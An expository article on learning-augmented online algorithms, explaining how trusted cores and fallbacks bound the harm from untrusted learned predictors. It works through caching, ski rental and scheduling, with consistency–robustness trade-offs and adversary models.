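# Learning-augmented algorithms as a template for bounding harm from learned components

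## How an untrusted learned component is placed inside a trusted procedure

A learning-augmented algorithm takes advice from a machine-learned model and has a mathematical proof that limits the harm bad advice can do. Such algorithms attract interest because trained models often outperform hand-written rules but come with no limit on how badly they may perform on a particular input. Engineers have also put unproved components inside proved ones in databases, numerical optimization and flight control. For all of these designs, one can ask what would still be true if an adversary replaced the learned component and chose its outputs to do the most harm.

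*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) gives two reasons why trained models fail in use. First, training minimizes average loss, so it can reduce the error on most inputs while raising it on a few outliers. Second, the usual guarantees about accuracy hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which stops being true when conditions drift or when someone picks inputs to fool the model. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cloud service whose cache runs a learned policy tuned for good average performance. No stated bound covers the policy's behavior once request patterns leave the range on which the service's engineers evaluated it. Better training may make such failures rarer, but it does not provide a bound that holds for every input.

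### Proposals, checks and fallbacks

The common remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds trusted components around it. The learned component proposes an answer or an action, and the designer assumes nothing about its outputs. A trusted core, which has been proved correct or verified, checks the proposal or limits the component's choices. When the proposal fails, a trusted fallback algorithm that works without the learned component takes over.

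Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the arrangement with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a faster, more complicated program. They run the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not alter, add or delete them. When the program finishes, the same object checks the order in one pass through the list. A timer is set to the fast program's claimed running time. If the timer runs out or the list is out of order, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

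The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a human could replace it. The ban on altering items matters as much as the check, because a program that replaced every item with a zero would still produce an ordered list. An adversary that replaced the fast program could still waste time, but only until the timer runs out, after which the system runs at the speed of Bubble Sort.

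The guarantee depends on the trusted part. According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part runs within its time limits, and that the simple program works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. If the untrusted sorter could overwrite the timer, the guarantee would no longer hold, even if Bubble Sort had no flaws.

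### Online problems and the competitive ratio

Sorting is an easy case because it is quick to check whether an answer is right. Often no such check exists when the algorithm has to decide. In an online problem, the input arrives piece by piece, and the algorithm must commit to a decision on each piece before it receives the next.

Caching is the standard example. A cache is a small, fast memory with room for *k* pages, placed in front of a large, slow one. A request for a page that is not in the cache is a miss. The system then fetches the page and, if the cache is full, evicts another to make room. The goal is to minimize the number of misses. The algorithm decides only which page to evict, and the best choice depends on future requests.

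Theorists measure such an algorithm against the offline optimum, the lowest cost that anyone could achieve with the whole request sequence known in advance. For caching, Bélády's rule attains it: evict the page whose next request lies furthest in the future. An algorithm A has competitive ratio *c* if, for every request sequence σ,

cost_A(σ) ≤ *c* · OPT(σ) + *b*,

where OPT(σ) is the offline optimum and *b* is a constant that does not depend on the sequence. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, credit the measure to Sleator and Tarjan, who introduced it for paging and for searching lists.

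Without predictions, no deterministic caching algorithm has a ratio below *k*. If there are *k* + 1 pages and each request is for the one missing from the cache, the algorithm misses every time, while Bélády's rule misses about once in *k* requests on the same sequence. An algorithm that makes random choices can lower the ratio as far as the harmonic number H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of *k*. For a cache of 100 pages, the two limits are 100 and about 5.2.

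Algorithms tend to perform better in practice than these worst-case figures. *Online Algorithms beyond Competitive Analysis* (Im, Megow and colleagues, 2025) points out that many deterministic caching policies share the same worst-case ratio, although some, such as evicting the least recently used page, can do far better than others on realistic requests. Predictions can help an algorithm exploit the regularity of ordinary requests, but it is difficult to use them without losing the worst-case bound.

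### A cache that takes learned advice

The obvious method is to have a predictor estimate when each page will next be requested, and to apply Bélády's rule to the estimates. With perfect estimates, this matches the offline optimum. With imperfect ones, it can incur arbitrarily many times as many misses as the optimum, as Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show for a cache that holds two pages. In one instance of their construction, each round requests page *a* once, then alternates between *b* and *c*, 500 times each. Nearly all the predictions are exact, but whenever *a* appears, the predictor estimates that its next request is two steps away, when it is actually a whole round away. The policy therefore keeps *a* and misses on every *b* and every *c*. That makes 1,000 misses a round where the optimum has two, and the ratio grows with the length of the round.

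Changing the rule to evict any page whose predicted time has already passed also fails. If the predictor gives popular pages times that are slightly too early, the changed rule evicts exactly those pages.

In *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build a trusted core called GUARD around policies of this kind. GUARD divides the run into phases. At the start of each phase, it lists every page in the cache as old, then removes a page from the list when that page is requested or evicted. A new phase begins when the list is empty and another page must be evicted.

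The learned policy chooses what to evict unless the requested page was itself evicted earlier in the same phase. In that case, at least one old page has stayed in the cache, unrequested, since before that eviction. Evicting the idle page instead would have avoided this miss, and Bélády's rule never produces such a pattern, so GUARD can detect a probable mistake after the fact without computing the optimal solution. It then overrides the learned policy for this one eviction and removes a random page from the old list. It also guards the returning page so that the learned policy cannot evict it again before the next phase.

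With perfect predictions, the warning sign never appears, the core never interferes and the cache matches the optimum. With arbitrary predictions, the expected number of misses is at most 2H_k + 2 times the optimum (up to an additive constant), or about 12.4 times for a cache of 100 pages. That is more than twice the 5.2 attainable without a predictor, so a user of GUARD accepts a weaker worst-case bound for a chance at optimal performance. The bookkeeping adds a constant amount of work per request, though Zhao and colleagues note that this excludes the work of running the predictor.

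The core around the sorter rejects a wrong answer before anyone uses it, but GUARD's core cannot check whether an eviction is bad when the policy proposes it. It therefore allows mistakes and limits their cumulative effect. Its guarantee covers only the number of misses, since a cache delivers the right page even after a miss.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

The bound of 2H_k + 2 is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every input and every output of the learned component. A statistical guarantee holds on average or with high probability, given assumptions about how the data arise. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, first presented in 2018, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) contrast their approach, which assumes nothing about the input or the predictor, with earlier work, which often assumed that inputs follow some distribution. In *Algorithms with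 Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) describe a design with a statistical guarantee, a learned filter that reports whether an item belongs to a set. The filter's designers estimate its rate of false alarms from test queries, and the estimate is accurate only to the extent that future queries resemble the test queries.

A bound on expected cost needs an assumption about the data if the expectation is over future requests. GUARD's bound needs no such assumption because its expectation is over the random evictions that the core makes.

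A predictor's good average accuracy also does not guarantee that the system using it will perform well. In the two-page example, the predictions are off by an average of one position per request, which would be an excellent result in most accuracy tests, but the cache still misses on 1,000 of the 1,001 requests in a round. Very few of the predictions are wrong, but one of them occurs at the point where it causes these misses.

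### What the adversary may see

Proofs of worst-case guarantees assume that an adversary chooses the input, and for randomized algorithms the result depends on what that adversary knows. Albers writes in *Online algorithms* that the crucial question is whether the adversary may see the outcomes of the algorithm's earlier random choices. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's description but cannot see those outcomes, and it has to fix the entire request sequence before the run starts. An adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing how the algorithm answered the previous ones.

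The distinction makes no difference for a deterministic algorithm, because anyone who has the algorithm's description can compute every answer in advance. This is how the opponent in the argument above always knew which page was missing. Random evictions hide that information from an oblivious adversary, which is why the bound improves from *k* to H_k.

Ben-David and colleagues show how much of the gain from randomization is lost against two kinds of adaptive adversary. The adaptive online adversary must serve each of its own requests as it makes them, while the adaptive offline adversary may wait until the end and serve them all optimally. Randomization does not help against the offline adversary, because if a randomized algorithm achieves a given ratio against it, some deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. For caching, the lowest achievable ratio against it is therefore *k* again.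 A policy that evicts a random page has ratio *k* against the online adversary, but the offline adversary can force the ratio up to *k* · H_k, about 519 for a cache of 100 pages.

Therefore, no algorithm can keep GUARD's cap of 12.4 for 100 pages against an adaptive offline adversary. The cap holds for request sequences fixed in advance. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii also assume the input is fixed in advance, and Kumar and colleagues prove their randomized ski-rental bounds against an oblivious adversary.

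Whether that model is fair depends on the system. Readers of a news site do not choose articles according to what the server has cached, but a hostile client can time the responses to work out what the cache holds and choose its next request accordingly. A learned eviction policy raises a similar problem from inside the system, because it reads the current contents of the cache, which reveal past random choices. A proof that covers only predictions fixed in advance does not cover a component that reacts to those choices.

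### Origins

Control engineers used this arrangement well before the theory of algorithms with predictions existed. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* (2014) traces it to the Simplex framework, which Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s and 2000s. Simplex lets a high-performance controller run a machine and switches to a simpler one before safety is lost. Mehmood (2021) describes the trusted part of the original design as the simple controller and the module that decides when to switch. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller based on the older control laws of the 747. Crenshaw (2008) saw Simplex as a more general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features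 of the other.

Work on databases was a separate starting point. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017, published 2018), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues replaced the index that locates a record in a sorted table with a model that guesses the record's position. They reported that it was up to 70% faster than conventional B-trees. They conceded that machine learning cannot give the guarantees people expect from an index, but answered that a local search around the guess corrects any error. Their evidence was experimental, and Kumar and colleagues remarked that they had proved no guarantees for their methods.

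In 2018, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii set out a general framework that treats the predictor as a black box, and gave a caching algorithm whose ratio improves with the predictions but never exceeds a fixed multiple of H_k. Kumar and colleagues did the same for job scheduling and for ski rental, the problem of whether to rent or buy skis when the length of the season is unknown. They stated their results as pairs of numbers, one for exact predictions (consistency) and one for arbitrary predictions (robustness). Algorithms with predictions were one of three themes when 45 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in November 2025 to discuss online algorithms. Language models are now possible predictors too, but Zhao and colleagues stress that the existing theorems do not automatically extend to them. Even if a language model supplies an input of the right type, they argue, any guarantee still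 needs a new model of the problem and a new proof.

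## Consistency, robustness and smoothness

The two numbers that Kumar and colleagues prove for each algorithm are both competitive ratios. They differ in the predictions that the adversary may supply. Let *x* be the unknown part of the input, *y* the prediction of it, and ALG(*x*, *y*) the resulting cost. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define

consistency *c* = sup over *x* of ALG(*x*, *x*) / OPT(*x*),

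robustness *r* = sup over *x* and *y* of ALG(*x*, *y*) / OPT(*x*),

where the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. Both are worst cases over the input. For consistency, the adversary chooses the input but has to hand over a correct prediction of it. For robustness, it chooses the prediction too. Since it could always choose the correct one, *r* is never below *c*.

Smoothness covers the predictions in between. It needs a measure of error, η, which equals zero when the prediction is exact, and a function *f* that never decreases as η grows. The algorithm's ratio must be at most *f*(η) for every input and every prediction. If the algorithm is randomized, all three definitions use its expected cost.

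A smoothness bound does not imply robustness. Zhao and colleagues stress that *f* may grow without limit, in which case the bound allows any ratio once the prediction is bad enough. Robustness only has to be finite and need not equal the best ratio attainable without predictions. GUARD's robustness is 12.4, for example, while the best ratio without predictions is 5.2. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii instead define consistency as the limit of the ratio as the error shrinks to zero. The two definitions differ only for algorithms whose ratio jumps at the slightest error, which theorists call brittle.

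### Ski rental with blind trust

In ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *B*. She does not know in advance how many days, *x*, she will ski. If she did, she would rent when *x* < *B* and otherwise buy on the first day, so the optimal cost is OPT = min{*x*, *B*}. Without a prediction, the best deterministic plan is the break-even rule, which is to rent for *B* − 1 days and buy on day *B*. It costs *x* if the season is shorter than *B* days and 2*B* − 1 otherwise, which is just under twice OPT. Choosing the purchase day at random lowers this ratio to e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

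Suppose a predictor forecasts *y* days. A skier who trusts it completely buys on day one if *y* ≥ *B* and otherwise never buys. Kumar and colleagues show that she pays at most OPT + η, where η = |*x* − *y*|. If the forecast is long but the season is short, she pays *B* ≤ *y* = *x* + η = OPT + η. If the forecast is short but the season is long, she pays *x* = *y* + η < *B* + η = OPT + η. Otherwise the forecast and the season fall on the same side of *B*, and she pays the optimum.

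Blind trust therefore has consistency 1 and a smoothness curve of 1 + η/OPT, but no robustness. If *B* = 100 and the forecast is one day, a skier who skis for 10,000 days pays 10,000 when 100 would have been enough, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the season.

### The rule with a trust parameter

Kumar and colleagues restore a limit by moving the two purchase dates. The skier fixes λ between 0 and 1 before the season. If the forecast is long (*y* ≥ *B*), she buys at the start of day λ*B* instead of day one. If it is short, she buys at the start of day *B*/λ instead of never. Fractions round up to whole days.

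When the forecast is long, a season that ends before day λ*B* costs her only rent, which is optimal. If the season reaches day λ*B* but ends before day *B*, she pays *B* for the skis and less than λ*B* in rent, while the optimal cost is *x*. The ratio is largest when *x* is smallest, at λ*B*, where it is at most (*B* + λ*B*)/λ*B* = 1 + 1/λ. If the season lasts *B* days or more, she pays the same amount, but the optimal cost is *B*, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ.

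When the forecast is for a short season, she pays the optimum if the season lasts at most *B* days. If it lasts longer but ends before day *B*/λ, she pays *x* and the optimum is *B*, so the ratio is below 1/λ. If the season reaches day *B*/λ, she has paid less than *B*/λ in rent plus *B* for the skis, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ.

The ratio never exceeds 1 + 1/λ, which is the robustness bound. When the forecast is exact, the ratio is at most 1 + λ for a long season and 1 for a short one, so the consistency bound is 1 + λ. For large *B*, no deterministic rule can lower one of these bounds without raising the other.

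With *B* = 100 and λ = 1/2, the bounds are 1.5 and 3. The figures below, calculated from the rule, show how the costs change with λ for the same *B*.

| λ | Purchase day after a long forecast | Purchase day after a short forecast | Bounds *c* and *r* | Cost of a long season forecast correctly (optimum 100) | Largest ratio | Largest excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 and 2 | 199 | 1.99 | 99 |
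| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 and 3 | 149 | 2.99 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 and 11 | 109 | 10.99 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.01 and 101 | 100 | 100.99 | 9,999 |

At λ = 0.1, if the forecast is for a long season but the season ends on day 10, the skier pays nine days' rent plus the price of the skis, 109 in all, when the optimum is 10. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 saves her 40 when a long forecast is right, but more than triples the worst-case ratio of her cost to the optimum. She keeps the ratio of 2 available without a predictor only at λ = 1, where she ignores the forecast.

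The meaning of λ varies across the literature. Kumar and colleagues' own job-scheduling algorithm has a consistency of 1/λ and a robustness of 2/(1 − λ), so a larger λ there means more trust in the prediction. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) uses the opposite convention and notes that a change of parameter makes the results comparable.

The robustness proof can also omit the forecast. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, treat time as continuous and observe that buying at time *T* keeps the ratio at or below *r* exactly when *T* lies between *B*/(*r* − 1) and *B*(*r* − 1). For *r* = 3 and *B* = 100, the window runs from day 50 to day 200. A learned component could pick any moment in this window, for any reason, and the bound of 3 would hold, so the trusted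 core only has to enforce the window. Kumar and colleagues' rule uses the window's two endpoints.

Their randomized version draws the purchase day from a distribution that depends on λ and the forecast. At λ = 1/2 and *B* = 100, its formulas give a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.61. Both are better than the deterministic version's 1.5 and 3, but they hold only against an oblivious adversary. The 2018 conference paper claimed a slightly stronger robustness, 2.58 in this example, which the authors later corrected.

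### What happens between the extremes

When the forecast has error η, Kumar and colleagues bound the deterministic ski-rental rule's ratio by 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT). Benomar and Perchet analyze the same rule more tightly and replace the factor 1/(1 − λ) with 1 + λ, which lowers the slope from 10 to 1.9 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1/2 the improved bound is 1.5 + 1.5η/OPT. It reaches the robustness cap of 3 when the error equals the optimum, and the guarantee stays at 3 for any larger error.

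Consistency and robustness do not determine how steeply the cost bound rises with forecast error. Benomar and Perchet keep the early purchase date and move the late one to some point between *B* and *B*/λ, without changing either bound. With λ = 1/2 and *B* = 100, buying on day 150 instead of day 200 after a short forecast raises the slope from 1.5 to 2. Buying on day 100 removes smoothness entirely. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 199 instead of 100, so an error of one day costs her 99.

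### Choosing a measure of error

A smoothness theorem depends on its measure of error, and the obvious measure can be a poor one. In ski rental, |*x* − *y*|, the gap between the season's length and the forecast, can be large even when the mistake does no harm. Suppose the forecast is 200 days and the season lasts 10,000. The error is 9,800, but with λ = 1/2 and *B* = 100 the skier buys on day 50, as she would have with a perfect forecast, and pays 149 when the optimal cost is 100. With an error that large, the smoothness formula is useless, and the theorem guarantees only a ratio of 3.

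For caching, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii add up the distances between the predicted and actual times of each page's next request, then divide the total by the optimal number of misses. The total alone would double if the same sequence ran twice, although the ratio of misses would stay the same. Dividing by the number of requests would not fix this, because repeating the last request many times with correct predictions lowers the average without changing the number of misses. When divided by the optimal number of misses, the error of the predictor that ruined the two-page cache is about 500.

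When a prediction has many parts, the analyst also has to decide how to combine their errors. *Learning-Augmented Online Packet Scheduling with Deadlines* (2023) notes that a sum does not distinguish one large error from many small ones, and that a maximum does not show how many errors are large. The paper uses the maximum, although it acknowledges that this penalizes a forecast that has the right pattern but is one time step late.

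Counting the wrong entries in a prediction can overstate its error. In interval scheduling, an algorithm accepts as many non-overlapping requests for a resource as it can, and the prediction lists the requests that will arrive. *Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (2023) measures the error as the largest number of non-overlapping requests among the wrong entries, whether missing or superfluous. A hundred wrong requests for the same hour then count as one. The paper requires that an improved prediction never receive a larger error, and that the error be neither too small nor too large to separate good algorithms from bad ones.

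In *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, Lindermayr and Megow (2022) predict the order of jobs rather than their lengths, because a scheduler can minimize the sum of completion times on one machine just by running shorter jobs first. They measure error by how much each wrongly ordered pair adds to that sum. If ten jobs have lengths 1 to 10 and each is forecast as one unit too short, the order is still right, so the schedule is optimal and the error is zero. The summed error in the lengths, however, is 10. The earlier bound of Kumar and colleagues uses this summed error multiplied by the number of jobs, so with an optimum of 220 it is 45% higher than for a perfect forecast.

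A guarantee can fail when the form of the prediction changes. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) let the predictor supply a probability distribution over season lengths. This suits a skier who will probably either give up after two days or ski for 2*B* days, since any single number would misrepresent her prospects. They measure the error η by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns the forecast distribution into the true one. They prove that the bound of OPT + η does not carry over to this setting, even with an extra allowance of order *B*^(1−ε) for some small ε. Their algorithm's cost exceeds OPT by order √*B* while the distance is at most 1. The excess then grows in proportion to the distance, up to a cap of order *B* log *B*.

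### Deciding before the error is known

The skier learns the prediction error η only when the season ends, after she has bought or rented the skis, so she cannot use it to set λ. Zhao and colleagues note that an error revealed late is enough for a proof, but a system that adjusts its trust in the prediction as it runs needs an earlier signal and a separate theorem about that signal.

Protection would be easy if the skier knew the forecast's error in advance. Cui and Dinitz explain that if the guarantee for that error allowed an excess above *B*, she could buy on day one, which never costs more than *B*. Without this knowledge, she has to hedge from the start. Their algorithm waits √*B* days beyond the purchase date that would be best if the forecast were true, but never more than √*B* days past the point at which the forecast gives a longer season a probability of at most 1/√*B*. With *B*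 = 100, these figures are ten days and 10%. The limit on the delay caps the excess, because a bad forecast could otherwise postpone the purchase indefinitely.

Angelopoulos and colleagues look for a rule that does well over the whole range of possible errors. They compare each rule with an ideal skier who knows the length of the season but must still respect the robustness bound on every input, and they minimize either the largest or the average gap between the two. A user can give more weight to the errors she thinks likely. If she weights all errors equally and puts no limit on them, every purchase date from *B* onward (within the window) has the same largest gap. They break the tie in favor of *B*, so a skier who knows nothing about the quality of her forecast follows the break-even rule. For users who have a distribution over outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose minimizing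 the average cost over the worst fraction of cases, with the fraction set by the user's aversion to risk.

### Replacing the error with a probability

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) drops error functions. It argues that analysts choose these functions by intuition, so results on the same problem are hard to compare, and a function may favor the algorithm it was designed for. In the paper's model, every prediction is a suggested answer to the current request, such as which page to evict. Each suggestion is independently bad with probability β. Good suggestions come from a guide and bad ones from an adversary, both of whom know all the requests. Setting β = 0 gives consistency, β = 1 gives robustness, and the values in between give smoothness.

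They also offer a general recipe for using such suggestions. With probability τ, the algorithm follows the suggestion, provided it is an answer that the original algorithm might have given. Otherwise it answers as the original would. A larger τ means more trust, the reverse of λ. Applied to a standard randomized caching algorithm, the recipe gives a ratio of at most

min{2/(τ(1 − β)), 2H_k/(1 − τβ), *k*}.

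For a cache of 100 pages and τ = 1/2, this comes to 4 when all suggestions are perfect, 8 when half are bad and about 20.7 when all are bad. GUARD does better with perfect suggestions (1) and with all bad ones (12.4), but it works only for caching, while the recipe applies to almost any online algorithm.

An engineer may find β easier to estimate than a sum of distances, because it resembles an ordinary failure rate. However, using any β below 1 means assuming that the learned component's failures are independent. A model that fails on a whole class of requests at once breaks that assumption. Dallot and colleagues partly allow for changing accuracy by proving their bounds for every stretch of the sequence, so a period with a higher β has its own guarantee. The bound for β = 1 needs no failure rate, but it still assumes that the adversary writes its suggestions without seeing the algorithm's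 coin tosses.

The model also ignores the size of a mistake. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that error functions are more informative for problems with a single decision, such as ski rental. Knowing that one forecast in ten is bad does not help the skier much if a bad forecast could be off by one day or by a thousand.

### Ratios and absolute losses

Robustness limits the cost to a multiple of the optimum, so it permits large losses when the optimum is large. At λ = 0.1 and *B* = 100, a season wrongly forecast as long costs 109 instead of the optimal 10 if it ends on day 10. A season wrongly forecast as short costs 1,099 instead of the optimal 100 if it lasts 1,000 days. The ratios are almost equal, at 10.9 and 10.99, but whoever pays for the error loses 99 in the first case and 999 in the second.

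Ranking rules by worst-case ratio can also give a different result from ranking them by worst-case excess. When *B* = 100, buying on day one regardless of the forecast costs at most 99 more than the optimum, and the break-even rule has the same worst-case excess. But buying on day one has a worst-case ratio of 100, reached in a one-day season, while the break-even rule has a worst-case ratio of 1.99.

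Cui and Dinitz state their main result as the excess cost over the best policy for the true distribution. Suppose the season lasts 50 or 200 days with equal probability and *B* = 100. The best policy for a skier who knows these odds costs 100 on average, while someone with hindsight would pay 75 on average. They don't use the hindsight cost as the benchmark because no prediction of the odds can close that gap.

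In long-running problems, a constant ratio allows the excess over the optimum to keep growing. If the optimum for a 100-page cache is a million misses, GUARD's guarantee allows 12.4 million. *Online Paging with a Vanishing Regret* (2020) aims instead for an additive bound that grows more slowly than the number of requests, so the excess per request tends to zero.

Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, study a related conflict in problems where an algorithm chooses an action each round and is penalized for changing it. One known algorithm for a one-dimensional version keeps its total loss within three times the optimum, but its excess over the best fixed action can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Online gradient descent makes that excess grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but its competitive ratio is unbounded. They prove that no algorithm can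 achieve both a constant ratio and this slower growth. But the conflict remains when both measures are differences, and they trace it to other mismatches, such as one measure comparing the algorithm with a fixed action and the other with an optimum that may change its action. The result therefore does not show that limits on ratio and on excess are always incompatible.

When the optimum is zero, the competitive ratio is undefined, and the additive constant in the bound is the whole permitted loss. In Dallot and colleagues' caching result, this constant is 2*k*, or 200 misses for a cache of 100 pages.

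A robustness ratio gives an absolute cap only if the optimum is bounded. In ski rental, the optimum (OPT) never exceeds the price of the skis, *B*, so a robustness of *r* limits the excess over OPT to (*r* − 1)*B*, or 200 when *r* = 3 and *B* = 100. In caching, the optimum has no such bound, because the optimal number of misses can grow as long as requests keep arriving.

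## Why making more of good predictions weakens protection against bad ones

In ski rental, lowering λ improves consistency but worsens robustness. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off in ski rental and many other problems. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm improves one of its two ratios without worsening the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of ratio pairs that such algorithms achieve. Zhao and colleagues call a frontier tight only when it comes with a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm in the same model can do better.

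### Two seasons that begin alike

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, by Alexander Wei and Fred Zhang, derives the lower bound for ski rental from two seasons that start in the same way. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 100 to buy, the forecast is for 1,000 days, and the skier wants a consistency of 1.1. If the forecast is right, the optimum is 100, so she may spend at most 110. Renting all season would cost 1,000, so she has to buy by the start of day 11, after at most ten days' rent.

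In the other season the forecast is the same, but the snow melts on the day she buys. Until then the two seasons look the same to her, so a deterministic rule makes her buy on the same day in both. If that is day 11, she pays 110 when the optimum is 11, a ratio of 10. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse. A deterministic rule with a consistency of 1 + λ therefore has a robustness of at least 1 + (*B* − 1)/(λ*B* + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as *B* grows. Kumar and colleagues' rule attains this limit.

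The skier has to commit before she can tell the two seasons apart. Better training would not help, because the forecast for the long season is already perfect.

Choosing the purchase day at random makes the trade-off less severe. Wei and Zhang treat the probability of buying on each day as an unknown, which turns both ratios into linear constraints. They find that a robustness of γ requires a consistency of at least γ ln(γ/(γ − 1)). When the skis are expensive and the consistency is 1.01, the best possible robustness is about 51, compared with 101 for a deterministic rule.

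The same argument works for other problems. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which is about buying energy, compares two instances that begin the same way. An algorithm that does well when the advice is right must buy a substantial amount during this shared beginning, and it does worse because of this purchase in the instance where the advice is wrong.

The conflict can also arise when all the decisions come at once. *A Consistency-Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization* (2026) studies how to assign jobs to machines before their running times are known. One instance of its construction has five machines, four jobs that certainly take an hour each, and four that should take 15 minutes each but could take 100 hours each. If the forecast is right, all the jobs can finish within an hour, but only when the four short jobs share a machine. Any other assignment takes at least an hour and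 a quarter. If the short jobs instead take 100 hours each, the shared machine runs for 400 hours, whereas giving each of them its own machine would have taken 100. A consistency below 1.25 therefore means a robustness of at least 4.

### What the last percent costs

The trade-off is milder in non-clairvoyant scheduling. One machine has to process a set of jobs, and each job's length is unknown until it finishes. The scheduler can pause jobs or run several at once at reduced speed, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their completion times. Without predictions, the best method is round-robin, which gives every unfinished job an equal share of the machine and has a ratio of 2.

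A scheduler that relies completely on its forecasts runs one job at a time in the predicted order. Suppose it has 100 jobs, each forecast to take one hour. The first job takes an hour while the other 99 wait. If those 99 then turn out to need only an instant each, the completion times add up to about 100 hours. Running them first would have reduced the sum to about one hour. Wei and Zhang prove that any fully consistent scheduler with *n* jobs has a robustness of at least *n*.

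Until recently, theorists did not know how fast this risk shrinks when the scheduler gives up a little consistency. At a consistency of 1 + ε, Wei and Zhang's lower bound on robustness was of order 1/√ε, while the best known algorithm had robustness of order 1/ε. *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions* (Benomar and Perchet, 2026) gives the exact frontier for deterministic algorithms. For small ε, the best robustness they can achieve is about 1/√ε + 1/6.

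Their algorithm compares its objective value so far with the optimal value if every unfinished job ended at that instant. It keeps the ratio of the two at or below a chosen limit *R*. While the ratio is below *R*, it runs only the next job in the predicted order. When the ratio reaches *R*, it also gives time to the waiting jobs. Every deterministic algorithm with robustness *R* must stay within this limit at every moment, even when the predictions are correct, because an adversary could end all the unfinished jobs right then and the algorithm would have behaved the same until then. Wei and Zhang had used this adversary only when the first job finishes.

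The table compares the problems at a consistency of 1.01, when skis are expensive and there are many jobs. The two randomized figures are calculated from the published formulas.

| Problem | Algorithms | Robustness | Could another algorithm do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental | Deterministic | 101 | No |
| Ski rental | Randomized | About 51 | No |
| Scheduling | Deterministic | About 10 | No |
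| Scheduling | Randomized, with predicted job lengths | About 6.7 | Unknown |

One likely reason for the gap between the problems is that the skier makes a single purchase she cannot undo, while the scheduler can hedge a little at a time. The tradeoff is much worse in some other problems, such as metrical task systems, where the total cost includes both serving requests and changing the system's state. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) gives an algorithm whose cost is at most 1 + ε times that of following the advice. Its robustness bound grows exponentially in 1/ε, and the paper shows that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Caching is also a metrical task system, yet GUARD achieves both full consistency and a finite worst-case ratio for it.

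The robustness lost for a given gain in consistency also changes along the frontier. In deterministic ski rental, improving consistency from 1.5 to 1.4 worsens robustness only from 3 to 3.5, while improving it from 1.1 to 1.01 worsens robustness from 11 to 101. Near the best worst-case ratio, a small loss of robustness can bring a much larger gain in consistency. In online bidding, an algorithm makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown target, and pays for all of them. Without predictions, the best randomized ratio is e, about 2.72. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (2026) shows that accepting a robustness of e + ε can improve consistency by order ε^(1/4), which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

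### Forecasts of odds and of the best offer

Cui and Dinitz find the same conflict when the forecast is a probability distribution over season lengths. If an algorithm's excess cost over the best policy for the true odds is at most of order √*B* under an exact forecast, it must be at least of order *B* log *B* under some wrong one, even if the algorithm is randomized. A skier without a forecast can keep the excess below *B* by buying on day one, so using the forecast this well adds a factor of log *B* to the worst-case excess. To limit this risk, they offer a version with a trust parameter, λ. It costs at most 1 + 1/λ times as much as the best policy whatever the forecast, but its bound for an exact forecast is higher by a factor of 1 + λ.

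Another case is the prophet inequality. A seller knows the probability distribution of each offer in advance, sees the offers one at a time, and must accept or refuse each on the spot. Theorists measure her expected takings as a share of the expected value of the highest offer, so larger ratios are better. Without a prediction, the largest share she can guarantee is 1/2. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, give her a prediction of the highest offer. They prove that if the prediction can be too high or too low, consistency and robustness add up to at most 1.

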